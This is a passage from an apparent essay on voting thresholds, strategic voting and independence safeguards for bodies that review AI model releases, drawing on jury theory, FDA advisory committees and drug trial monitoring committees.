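If the prior odds are nine to one and an unsafe approval is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the two logarithms cancel and the body needs more than 3.5 votes, a simple majority. If an unsafe approval is 100 times as bad, the formula gives 4.37, so the body should require five votes. At 1,000 times, it gives 5.2, so the body should require six. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when an unsafe approval is more than 9,216 times as bad. Above about 147,000 times, even seven yes votes would not justify a release.

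These ratios are hard to estimate, but a rough figure is often good enough. If a needless delay costs $10 million in lost sales and benefits to users, and an accident causes $1 billion of damage, the ratio is 100. Five votes remain the best requirement for any ratio between 36 and 576. The best requirement rises by one vote only when the ratio grows sixteenfold, so two people could disagree by a factor of ten about the damage and still choose the same rule.

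It matters more whose losses count. The company in the earlier example bears only a third of the harm from an unsafe approval, so its ratio is about 33 instead of society's 100. The formula then gives 3.97, and the company would choose four votes where society needs five. That one-vote difference raises unsafe approvals from 0.5% to 3.3%.

Possible capture is a reason to require more votes than the formula gives. In an example with the same cost ratio of 100 and prior odds of nine to one, the body has either no captured members or four, and the people writing its charter cannot tell which. Requiring five votes minimises the expected loss if the chance of four captured members is below about 5%. Six votes are best between 5% and 35%, and unanimity is best above 35%. A supermajority of six is therefore a reasonable precaution even for a company that believes its reviewers are probably honest.

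Charters usually express such rules as proportions, which can cause problems when the body changes size. In the formula, the evidence from a vote depends on the margin between yes and no, not on the share of yes votes. List gives the example of a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0 and a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct because its margin is 14 rather than 12. In a body of seven, a vote of five to two has a margin of three. If the body grew to 21 members and kept the same proportion, it would need a vote of 15 to six, a margin of nine, which is a far stricter standard. A vote of 12 to nine would preserve the original standard. If two of the seven members were absent, the equivalent vote would be four to one.

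List also shows that this result does not hold if members recognise one kind of case better than the other, which is likely in deployment review because dangers can be hidden. If members correctly approve 95% of safe models but correctly refuse only 60% of unsafe ones, a yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by only 2.4, while a no vote divides them by 12. One objection then outweighs two approvals, and at a cost ratio of 100 the body needs six votes instead of five.

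### Seven readers of one report

All these figures depend on the members' errors being independent, but in practice all seven members read the same test results. A secret ballot does not solve this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, methods or working conditions.

Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%. They also proved that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how little doubt the standard allows.

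A similar limit can apply to a release. Suppose that for one unsafe model in ten, the tests miss the danger and the report looks exactly like one on a safe model. Each member who reads it votes yes 80% of the time. A simple majority then approves 12.7% of unsafe models, a five-vote rule 8.9%, a six-vote rule 5.8% and unanimity 2.1%. Unanimity approved about one unsafe model in 78,000 when reports were reliable, compared with one in 48 here.

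If an unsafe approval is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, no vote in this example can justify a release. A reassuring report is ten times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so it can raise the odds of safety from nine to one to at most 90 to one, however many members agree with it. The body would do better to ask for further tests than to add members. If better tests halved the share of dangers missed, from one in ten to one in twenty, the limit would rise to 180 to one, and five votes of seven would again be enough to justify a release.

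Members may also rely on the same opinion. Suppose that in half of all reviews the seven adopt the view of one respected analyst, who is right 80% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. A simple majority then approves 11.7% of unsafe models and 88.3% of safe ones. Unanimity approves 10.0% of unsafe models and 50.5% of safe ones. Requiring seven votes instead of four still blocks many more safe models but hardly any more unsafe ones. If the members always adopted the analyst's view, every rule would produce the same results as asking the analyst alone.

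Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes. In 174,384 votes, 28 language models accepted or rejected items whose correct answers were known: factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai assumed that a hidden score lay behind each vote and estimated the correlation between these scores, where zero means independence and one means identical judgement. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families. It was typically close to one between repeated votes by the same model, so asking one model three times added almost nothing.

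In the simplest version of the model, all members are alike and each is wrong 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6 between members, a majority is still wrong about 14% of the time, even if the committee is infinitely large. When members' errors coincide more on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote, because all the members may have made the same mistake.

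Li and Hai also tested whether better voting thresholds reduce losses. They estimated error rates on half of the items, chose a threshold for each committee, and measured losses on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how harmful each type of error is, while treating the errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and taking correlations into account reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from weighing the harm of the two errors, which a company can do without measuring any correlation. The committees were made up of AI models answering questions with known answers, whereas a body that reviews a new model seldom finds out whether it was right. Human reviewers' errors may be more or less correlated than the models' errors, but colleagues who share an employer, a set of tests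 and a summary are unlikely to make nearly independent errors.

### Should experts have heavier votes?

If members differ in skill, the best rule gives more weight to the votes of more accurate members. Nitzan and Paroush proved that with independent errors each vote should have weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that member's probability of being right. The weight is 0.41 for a member who is right 60% of the time, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. A body with one 95% member and six 60% members should let the 95% member decide alone when the costs and the prior odds cancel out, because the other six weights add up to only 2.43. A member who votes yes on everything should have no weight, since that vote is equally likely whether the model is safe or not.

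Suppose the two safety testers in the seven-member body are right 90% of the time and the other five members 70%. At a cost ratio of 100 and prior odds of nine to one, the best weighted rule approves a model with at least two yes votes from the other five if both testers vote yes, and at least four if the testers disagree. If both testers vote no, the model fails however the others vote, so the testers can block a release together although neither has a formal veto.

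Reviewers' accuracy is hard to measure because needless refusals seldom come to light and severe accidents are too rare to produce a track record. The two testers may also make the same errors because they ran the same tests, in which case their combined votes deserve less than twice the weight of one. If executives assign the weights, they can reduce an inconvenient tester's weight without removing anyone from the body. Equal votes waste some expertise but are harder to manipulate.

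### The cost of reaching agreement

The threshold formula leaves out the effort of reaching agreement, which is central to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, on Econlib, considers a person choosing a rule for a group before knowing which decisions will come up. External costs, the losses that other people's decisions impose on that person, fall as more members have to agree. Decision costs, the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, rise with the number required. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

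The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise most steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. Supporters of a release who need five votes out of seven can do without a member who makes unreasonable demands, but if they need all seven, any member can block it. The legal member, for example, could refuse to approve a model until the company settled an unrelated budget dispute. In the formula, members vote no only when they think a model is unsafe, so it leaves out this kind of obstruction.

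Counting decision costs therefore favours a somewhat lower threshold than the formula gives, unless the possible damage is very large. Buchanan and Tullock accept near-unanimity when a decision could seriously harm individuals. Their example is zoning boards that may need the consent of almost all neighbouring owners before changing a plot's permitted use. Letting one person decide is the most efficient arrangement on decision costs alone, according to another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Most AI companies now come close to that arrangement.

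In their argument, external costs fall to zero under unanimity because everyone a decision could hurt has a vote and can refuse. This step does not carry over to a company, where the seven reviewers are employees and most potential victims of an unsafe release are outsiders. A hospital whose computers the model might help someone attack, for example, has no vote. Unanimity fully protects the seven members' interests, but it protects the hospital only if at least one member recognises the danger and votes no.

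## Do members vote and speak differently under different rules?

The error rates so far assume that, under any rule, every member votes yes when the evidence looks reassuring and no when it looks worrying. Members might vote differently if they consider when their own vote matters. Under unanimity, a no vote changes the outcome only if all the other members vote yes. A doubtful member of the seven can therefore reason that, if their vote matters, six competent colleagues think the model is safe, so the doubt is probably mistaken, and then vote yes. Economists call this strategic voting, which means choosing a vote for its effect on the outcome instead of to report one's own judgement. A member may do this in good faith, wanting only for the body to be right.

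When approval must be unanimous, a doubtful member's vote changes the outcome only if the other six members vote yes. Suppose the prior odds that a model is safe are nine to one and each member is independently right 80% of the time. Six honest yes votes raise the odds to 36,864 to one, and the seventh member's doubt lowers them to 9,216 to one. If an unsafe approval is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the doubtful member should vote yes. But the other six can reason in the same way, and if all seven suppress their doubts, a unanimous yes gives no information about whether the model is safe.

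### How unanimity can increase both errors

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled a jury in which everyone reasons like this and conviction requires a unanimous vote. For a body that needs unanimity to approve a release, approval corresponds to conviction, an unsafe approval to convicting an innocent defendant, and a needless refusal to acquitting a guilty one.

In equilibrium, meaning that no member would gain by voting differently alone, members with reassuring evidence always vote yes and doubtful members vote yes with some probability s. This probability settles where a doubtful member is indifferent between the two votes:

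prior odds × (1 − p)/p × [(p + (1 − p)s) / (1 − p + ps)]^(n − 1) = cost ratio

The fraction in square brackets compares how often another member votes yes on a safe model and on an unsafe one. For the seven-member body at a cost ratio of 100, s is 0.32, so a doubtful member votes yes about a third of the time. The table shows the results for bodies of seven and 13 members.

| Yes votes required | How members vote | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
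|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | Honestly | 0.47% | 85.2% |
| 7 of 7 | Honestly | 0.001% | 21.0% |
| 7 of 7 | Strategically | 0.43% | 36.2% |
| 8 of 13 | Honestly | 0.12% | 97.0% |
| 13 of 13 | Strategically | 0.53% | 32.5% |

Strategic voting removes most of the protection that unanimity seemed to offer. The seven members now approve about as many unsafe models as they would under a five-vote rule, and they still refuse almost two thirds of the safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury. In this example, a body of 13 approves more unsafe models and refuses more safe ones than the body of seven does. It also makes more errors of both kinds than it would under an eight-vote rule.

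The five-vote rule best balances the two errors and also gives members no reason to vote against their own judgement. A doubtful member decides the outcome only when the other six split four to two in favour. That split puts the odds of safety at 144 to one, but the member's own doubt lowers them to 36 to one. This is below the required 100 to one, so the member votes no.

The argument reverses if the company may release a model unless all seven members object. The vote of a member who thinks the model is safe can then change the outcome only when the other six object, and that member may join them against his or her own judgement.

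### Do people really vote this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. The experimenters secretly chose one of two jars, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each person saw one ball from the chosen jar, whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time, and then the group voted on which jar it was. In the unanimity rounds, a guilty verdict needed every vote. For those rounds, the theory predicts that people whose ball indicated innocence will still vote for guilt 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The observed rates were about 36% and 48%.

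Many people do vote strategically, but the larger groups did so less than the theory predicts. Even a small shortfall makes wrong convictions much rarer when all six members must agree. If each member wrongly votes for guilt 76% of the time, as the theory predicts, all six do so in 19% of cases. At the observed rate of strategic voting, all six would do so in only about 7%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted more wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer. The experiment supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of how individuals reason better than it supports their case against unanimity.

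### What discussion changes

In the original model, members vote without talking and can only convict or acquit. Coughlan (2000) changed both assumptions in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. When a real jury cannot agree, the judge declares a mistrial and prosecutors may try again. A seven-member review body would work like this if release needed seven yes votes, final rejection needed seven no votes, and any other result led to more tests and another vote. A doubtful member's vote would then also matter when the other six vote no, because an insincere yes would prevent a correct rejection. The 1997 version of the paper identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. This is a reason to let a review body postpone its decision as well as approve or reject.

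Coughlan also added a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. If all the members would agree once they knew everything, they report honestly in the poll and every voting rule works equally well. If they have different standards and know it, no rule guarantees that they will all tell the truth.

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) allows any form of discussion and finds that every rule short of unanimity makes the same set of outcomes possible, while unanimity makes only some of them possible. Suppose the members settle on an answer in discussion and then all vote for it. Under a four-, five- or six-vote rule, no single member can change the result by voting differently, so what members reveal in the discussion does not depend on which of these rules applies. Under unanimity, one member can still block the release.

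This result weakens the case for arguing over whether a release needs four votes or five, but it covers only which outcomes are possible, and two bodies with the same possible outcomes can still reach different ones. To show that the result does not depend on members casting votes that could only hurt them, Gerardi and Yariv also had to assume that the group contained no blind partisans, people who favour one answer whatever the facts. Courts try to remove such people during jury selection. A captured member who always votes yes is a blind partisan, and the threshold matters again once a body has a few of them.

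Discussion helps less if members slant what they say. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) uses a three-person jury to show why a unanimity rule encourages this. In an equivalent review body, three members have each run one test on a model. An eager member would approve the model if at least one of the three tests were reassuring, and a cautious member only if all three were. Nobody knows for certain which colleagues are cautious. Before voting, each member reports a test result to the others.

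Suppose an eager member's test went badly. Under unanimity, the member's report changes the outcome only if the other two tests went well and at least one colleague is cautious. In that case the eager member wants a release and can get it by hiding the bad result. Lying also carries no risk, because the member can still vote no and block the release if the other reports are bad too.

Under majority rule the same lie can backfire, because two eager colleagues whose own tests went badly might believe it and outvote the liar. A member's incentive to be honest depends on how likely colleagues are to be cautious. If each test is right 80% of the time and the model is as likely to be safe as not, then under Austen-Smith and Feddersen's conditions honest reporting is an equilibrium when the chance that any given colleague is cautious is between 36% and 64%. With tests that are right 95% of the time,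 the range widens to between 19% and 81%, so more reliable tests also make it easier for members to be candid. Under unanimity, members can share everything only if they all know that they would always agree.

The benefit of majority rule depends on members being unsure who is cautious, but in a company's review body everyone can guess how the product manager and the safety testers lean. By Coughlan's result, no voting rule can then guarantee that members will be candid, so it is risky to rely on their own accounts of tests that the others cannot inspect. Giving all seven members the raw results prevents anyone from hiding them.

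People in experiments are more open than the theory suggests. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) put people in groups of nine and varied whether members' interests conflicted and whether decisions needed a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different outcomes, much as the theory predicts. When members could talk freely, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule.

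Review bodies may be less candid than groups in voting experiments. *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* reports an experiment in which participants knew each other's leanings. Most told the truth, but the minority who understood the game best consistently lied. Members of a review body meet repeatedly, know each other's positions and have far more at stake than experimental subjects, so they have the time and motive to work out when lying would help them.

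### When the company chooses the tests

In practice, the company produces most of the evidence and shows every member the same report, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that each member holds a separate piece of evidence. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a persuader who wants a proposal to pass and chooses which test to run. The persuader cannot falsify the result, and the voters know exactly how the test works, but the persuader can still get a bad proposal through a majority vote by choosing a test whose different results win over different voters.

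Their three-voter example can be retold as a release decision. A model is safe in exactly one of three areas (hacking, biology and fraud), and nobody knows which. Each of three reviewers cares about a different area. A release is worth 1.1 to the reviewer whose area is safe and −1 to each of the other two. Without tests, each reviewer expects (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or −0.3, and votes no. If the company tested all three areas, two reviewers would learn that their areas were unsafe, and the release would be rejected by two votes to one.

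The company instead commissions a test that identifies only one of the unsafe areas. If the test shows that the model is unsafe for fraud, the hacking and biology reviewers each see an even chance that their own area is the safe one. Each now expects a payoff of 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.05, and votes yes. The other two reviewers approve whichever area the test identifies, so the company always gets its release with a truthful report, even though the model is always unsafe in two of the three areas.

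This tactic fails under a unanimity rule. The three reviewers' gains and losses always add up to −0.9, so no test result can make all three expect a gain, and at least one always votes no.

A stricter rule can also force the company to produce better evidence. Suppose three reviewers agree on what a safe model is, but the first needs to be 80% confident before approving one, the second 90% and the third 99%. The model has a 60% chance of being safe. Under majority rule, the company has to convince only the first two. It can use a test that passes every safe model and one unsafe model in six, because a pass then raises the chance that the model is safe to 90%. Under unanimity, the company also has to convince the third reviewer, so its test can pass only about one unsafe model in 66. The body approves every safe model under either rule. Alonso and Câmara prove that when voters rank the possible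 situations in the same order and would agree if they knew the truth, every voter prefers unanimity to any other rule.

The proof assumes that the company can make its test as accurate as it likes. If the best available test passed one unsafe model in ten, a pass would raise the chance that a model is safe only to 94%, and the strictest reviewer would refuse every model.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument against unanimity is strongest when members hold separate evidence. Alonso and Câmara's argument for unanimity is strongest when the company controls evidence that all members share. Deployment review is closer to the second situation, though testers who sit on the body may know things that the shared evidence leaves out. A company can get much of the benefit of unanimity without requiring it by letting the body specify the tests, because the company then can't choose a test that persuades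 just enough members.

### How the FDA changed its voting order

Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide something close to a natural experiment on voting. The FDA decides whether medicines and medical devices may go on sale, and for its hardest cases it convenes a committee of outside experts, such as doctors, statisticians and patient representatives. The FDA and the company seeking approval both send the members briefing material. The members question both sides, usually over a full day, then vote on questions written by the FDA about the product's safety, its effectiveness, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The committee only advises, and the FDA makes the decision.

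Members of the FDA's committees used to vote aloud in turn, each explaining their vote before the next person spoke. On 1 August 2007 they began voting simultaneously with electronic buttons, because the FDA wanted to stop early votes from influencing later ones. Members now reveal and explain their votes after the count.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how strong that influence had been. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, describes data on more than 10,000 votes. They estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. On average, only 9% of the votes cast in turn were actual herd votes, because an expert who is willing to follow others often agrees with them anyway. That is enough to matter in a close vote, and an outsider who reads the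 final count cannot tell which votes add no new judgement.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou analysed transcripts of 563 meetings held from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. After the change to simultaneous voting, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Discussions covered a wider range of subjects, members directed more of their questions to each other, and speaking time was more equal. Chan and Markou argue that members can be passive in discussion if they expect to hear colleagues' votes before casting their own, but must find out beforehand what the others know if everyone votes at once. When they accounted for the breadth of discussion, the direct effect of the voting procedure on unanimity shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

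Decisions may also have improved. After the change, a smaller share of the drugs that committees recommended later left the market or received a boxed warning, a prominent warning of serious risks. The share of drugs they recommended rose slightly, so the drop did not come from refusing more drugs. But all the committees switched on the same day, so no group kept the old procedure for comparison. Congress also passed a major drug safety law in September 2007, which makes it hard to credit the voting procedure alone. Even so, simultaneous voting takes almost no extra effort, and neither study gives a review body a reason to prefer voting in turn.

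Simultaneous voting does not remove the effect of who speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. This may be because early speakers persuade undecided colleagues before later speakers get a turn. In a company, speaking order often follows rank, so a chair who wants frank views should let the most senior person speak last.

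### Who should see the votes?

Members who vote simultaneously may still worry about the consequences once others learn how they voted. These worries matter a lot because one member's vote is unlikely to change the result. Under the five-vote rule, it does so only if exactly four of the other six members vote yes, which happens 1.5% of the time when those six vote honestly on an unsafe model. So even a member who is certain that the model is unsafe will rarely stop it by voting no. If managers can see the vote, a modest threat to the member's career may outweigh the small chance of stopping the model.

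*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* analyses committees whose members want the group to be right but also care about having personally voted for the right option. Its main example is the FDA's committees. In a larger committee, each vote is less likely to change the outcome, so these personal concerns have more influence on how members vote. An expert who fears blame for recommending a harmful drug may vote no too readily. In an AI company, members could feel pressure to vote yes if only executives can read the voting record, or to vote no if the public will read it after an accident.

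A secret ballot reduces both pressures. It also blocks the scheme in which an outsider promises to pay only for decisive yes votes, because the outsider cannot see who cast them. But a unanimous result reveals every vote, and in a small group people can often guess who voted which way when the result is split. Secrecy also prevents anyone from noticing that a particular member has voted yes on 30 models in a row. A company could address this by giving executives only the count and unsigned reasons, while someone outside management, such as a board committee, keeps a record of how each member voted.

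The body should record dissent even when the dissenters lose. *When Consensus Acquits*, a study of courts whose judges may be captured, points out that an honest court and a captured one look most alike when the verdict is unanimous. A single dissent shows that at least one judge was free to disagree. In the earlier calculation, seven independent members unanimously approved only about one in five safe models. A long run of unanimous approvals may have an innocent explanation, such as easy cases or shared evidence, but whoever oversees the body should ask for an explanation.

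Collecting written opinions before the meeting addresses several of these problems. Van Weelden (2008), in *Deliberation Rules and Voting*, shows that truthful discussion is harder to achieve when people speak in turn than when they speak simultaneously. If all seven members submit a page by the same deadline, and nobody sees another page before then, no member can adjust an opinion to fit the first speaker's. The two testers' doubts would then reach everyone before the product manager presents the launch plan, instead of appearing only on page 90 of the report. Members may find it awkward to abandon a written position, so the pages should set out evidence and open questions and leave the yes or no for the vote.

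## How do drug trial monitoring committees stay independent of the sponsor?

A company that tests its own drug is in much the same position as a company that reviews its own AI model. As the trial's sponsor, it pays for the study, wants the drug to succeed, and employs or hires most of the people involved. Sponsors of large trials therefore often appoint a monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who examine the results while the trial is running.

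In many trials, only the monitoring committee can see the results for each treatment group. A computer assigns patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. If patients on the new drug start dying faster, no single doctor is likely to notice, because each sees only a few deaths and some patients would have died anyway. Only someone who has the list of assignments and counts the deaths in both groups can tell.

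An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal monitoring committees in 1967. The group doubted that the people who design and run a trial could judge early signs of trouble objectively, according to the FDA's guidance for sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Drug companies mostly adopted such committees from the 1990s onward. US regulations still require one only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2025), an international standard agreed by regulators and industry, leaves the choice to the sponsor.

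In 2024 the FDA published a draft revision of its guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, but apparently had not finalized it by autumn 2026. The FDA's website still listed the 2006 version as final in July 2026, and its *Newly Added Guidance Documents* list, which runs to 20 October, contains no replacement.

### How a meeting runs

The FDA accepts monitoring committees of as few as three people, while DAMOCLES, a British research project, suggested four or five. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The DAMOCLES team reviewed earlier research, surveyed trials, interviewed experienced committee members and drew up a model charter. Its full report is *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005).

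Ideally, members receive a report at least two weeks before they meet. The open part covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality for all patients combined. The closed part compares outcomes between the treatment groups. These may be labelled A and B in case a copy reaches the wrong person, but the FDA recommends that members be told which group is which. Otherwise they could not weigh the drug's benefits against its harms.

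The sponsor and the trial's lead researchers attend the open session, where they can explain delays or share news from other trials. They then leave, and the committee members discuss the closed report with only the statistician who prepared it. Afterwards the committee tells the sponsor whether to continue the trial, change it, suspend enrolment or stop. It usually recommends continuing, and its written report can then be a single sentence, which does not reveal which group is doing better.

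The DAMOCLES project advised committee members to aim for unanimity and to vote only if a full discussion fails to produce it. It also said that the chair should give an opinion last, and that the committee should not routinely tell the trial's leaders how the vote split, because a three-to-two vote to continue would suggest that something in the data is worrying. Its review of research on small groups found that one person can more easily dominate a group of three or four, while members of a group of 12 or more may hesitate to speak.

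A unanimity rule can lead members to suppress doubts, as the jury models showed, but a monitoring committee can accommodate a doubtful member by recommending a warning to patients, a lower dose or an extra meeting in a month. These options make consensus less all-or-nothing than a vote on a release date.

### Advice that sponsors seldom refuse

The committee only advises. If it recommends stopping a trial, the sponsor decides whether to do so, and the FDA will "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. The committee therefore has less formal power than the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, which can halt a release. But DAMOCLES described disagreements between a committee and the sponsor or lead researchers as rare.

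This is partly because committees usually recommend continuing, which is normally what the sponsor wants. But a sponsor also has good reasons to accept a recommendation to stop. If the committee reports an excess of serious harm, the sponsor must investigate, and if the sponsor concludes that the drug may be responsible, it must report the finding to the FDA and all the doctors running the trial. The doctors generally inform the ethics committees, whose refusal is legally binding.

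The FDA can also ask for the committee's minutes and data after the trial. A sponsor that ignored a warning from the committee would later need the same agency's approval to sell the drug, and patients' lawyers might obtain the same documents. The sponsor also has little basis for disputing a warning, because the committee has seen the comparison between the groups and the sponsor normally has not.

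Pfizer accepted such a recommendation within about a day in December 2006. Its ILLUMINATE trial tested torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in patients at high risk of heart disease. About half took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and the rest took Lipitor alone. Pfizer had reportedly invested $800 million in torcetrapib, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (2006). It had hired a board of independent scientists, who reviewed the data every month, according to a news report republished by Global Action on Aging.

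A Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to submit torcetrapib for approval (Patient Care). Later that week, the trial's monitoring board told Pfizer that it had counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug, against 51 in the other group. Pfizer's chief executive said the news arrived on the Friday (Mail & Guardian). By 4 p.m. on Saturday, Pfizer had told the FDA that it was suspending the trial. It also ended all its other torcetrapib trials (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007). The FDA said it fully supported the decision (DAIC, *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial*, 2006).

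The torcetrapib case is good evidence that a committee can get a sponsor to act on bad news that will cost it a lot of money. The optimism at the investor meeting also suggests that the interim results had stayed secret. The case is weaker evidence about how sponsors behave when the advice conflicts with their interests. Once the deaths had come to light, Pfizer had little to gain from continuing, because the FDA was unlikely to approve a heart drug that increased mortality.

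The DAMOCLES charter also covers cases where the sponsor or steering committee (the trial's lead researchers) does not accept the monitoring committee's advice. It suggests a joint meeting, chaired by a senior member of the trials office or an outside expert, to share as much of the confidential data as the dispute requires. The sponsor or steering committee might still continue the trial, but it would have to defend that decision to people who had seen the evidence.

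### Rules and members chosen before the results arrive

A committee works under a charter, which the sponsor and the members agree on before anyone analyses results by treatment group, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out who may attend meetings, what data the members receive, how they handle conflicts of interest and how many must be present. If the sponsor proposed these rules halfway through the trial, nobody could be sure that the results had not influenced them.

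The DAMOCLES charter sets a quorum of at least one statistician and one doctor, normally including the chair. If the members present want to recommend something major, the chair first checks that the absent members agree, and calls a meeting of the full committee if they do not. In the seven-member AI review body, this rule would prevent three of the five members present from releasing a model while two colleagues were away.

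The FDA's 2024 draft also asks for written procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, including how the sponsor will inform the FDA and explain its reasons. These procedures would not stop a sponsor from replacing an awkward member.

Sponsors usually choose the members and pay them, so the FDA describes independence as a matter of degree. Apart from the fee for committee work, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor. The FDA's draft guidance applies the same rule to the sponsor's direct competitors. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve either, because early results could change whom they enrol or how they care for them.

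The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong known views on the treatment. A similar rule for AI review bodies could exclude both enthusiasts and many of the researchers who have thought hardest about the dangers. The FDA acknowledges that a very strict definition of independence likewise rules out the most knowledgeable people.

Merck's VIGOR trial showed why financial ties are a problem even if nobody can prove they changed a decision. The trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In November 1999, its monitoring committee saw that 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. It voted to let the trial continue. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair and his wife had owned more than $70,000 of Merck shares, and that the chair had agreed to do paid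 consulting for Merck around the end of the trial.

A committee without such ties might have made the same decision. The trial had only a few months left, and without a placebo group the members could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. But because of the ties, no one could simply trust the chair's judgement. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after the monitoring board of a later, placebo-controlled trial recommended stopping that trial.

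### How large a difference should stop a trial?

Checking trial data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. Statisticians measure the gap between two groups in standard errors, a unit based on how much the gap would vary by chance. In a trial with a single analysis, they usually call a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors significant. A drug that does nothing will pass that test 5% of the time. If the committee applies the same test at five evenly spaced looks and stops at the first significant result, such a drug will pass about 14% of the time.

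A stopping boundary fixes in advance how large the gap must be at each look. The best-known version, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, is very strict early on and becomes more lenient as data accumulate. At look k out of K planned looks, the gap must reach:

boundary = C × √(K / k)

The constant C keeps the overall chance of a false positive at the chosen level. For five looks and a 5% chance, C is 2.04.

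Suppose a trial has two equal groups and the committee meets after every 100 deaths, up to 500. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, so the standard error of the difference in deaths between the groups is √D after D deaths. These assumptions give the following boundary.

| Look | Deaths so far | Boundary in standard errors | Chance that a useless drug is over the boundary at this look | Smallest split that crosses it |
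|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 73 to 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 273 to 227 |

The required gap is 46 deaths at every look, because 2.04 × √(5/k) × √(100k) equals 45.6 for any k. At the first look, the drug would have to cut deaths by 63% for the committee to stop the trial. At the last look, a 17% cut is enough. The strict early boundaries have little downside, since the final test at 2.04 is only slightly harder to pass than the ordinary one at 1.96.

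The stopping boundary is advisory. Members may recommend continuing after the results cross it, for example because a new side effect has appeared. Stopping for benefit before the results reach the boundary is riskier, because the trial then loses its protection against false positives. A sponsor that is optimistic about its drug might welcome such a stop, which would bring the drug to market sooner and with less safety data, so the committee's independence can also protect patients.

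Both versions of the FDA's guidance accept weaker proof of harm than of benefit. The torcetrapib trial was stopped for harm when deaths stood at 82 against 51. That gap of 31 would not have been enough to stop the example trial for benefit. If the data were checked only once, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though monthly checks raise that figure.

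### Keeping the numbers from the sponsor

Traditionally, the trial's main statistician prepared the closed report. This person knows the trial best but may also sit in meetings about changing it. If the sponsor is considering a new main outcome measure, for example, the statistician knows which choice would make the drug look better. The FDA warns that even a facial expression could reveal this. In 2006 it thought the traditional arrangement had mostly worked well, though it saw advantages in a separate statistician. In its 2024 draft, the FDA says more firmly that a statistician from outside the company protects a trial best.

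An outside statistician may miss problems that an insider would spot. DAMOCLES found that committees with a fully independent statistician were less common than other types, mainly because people doubted that an outsider could do the right analyses. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, still reported controversy about how to do interim monitoring, despite broad agreement that certain trials need it.

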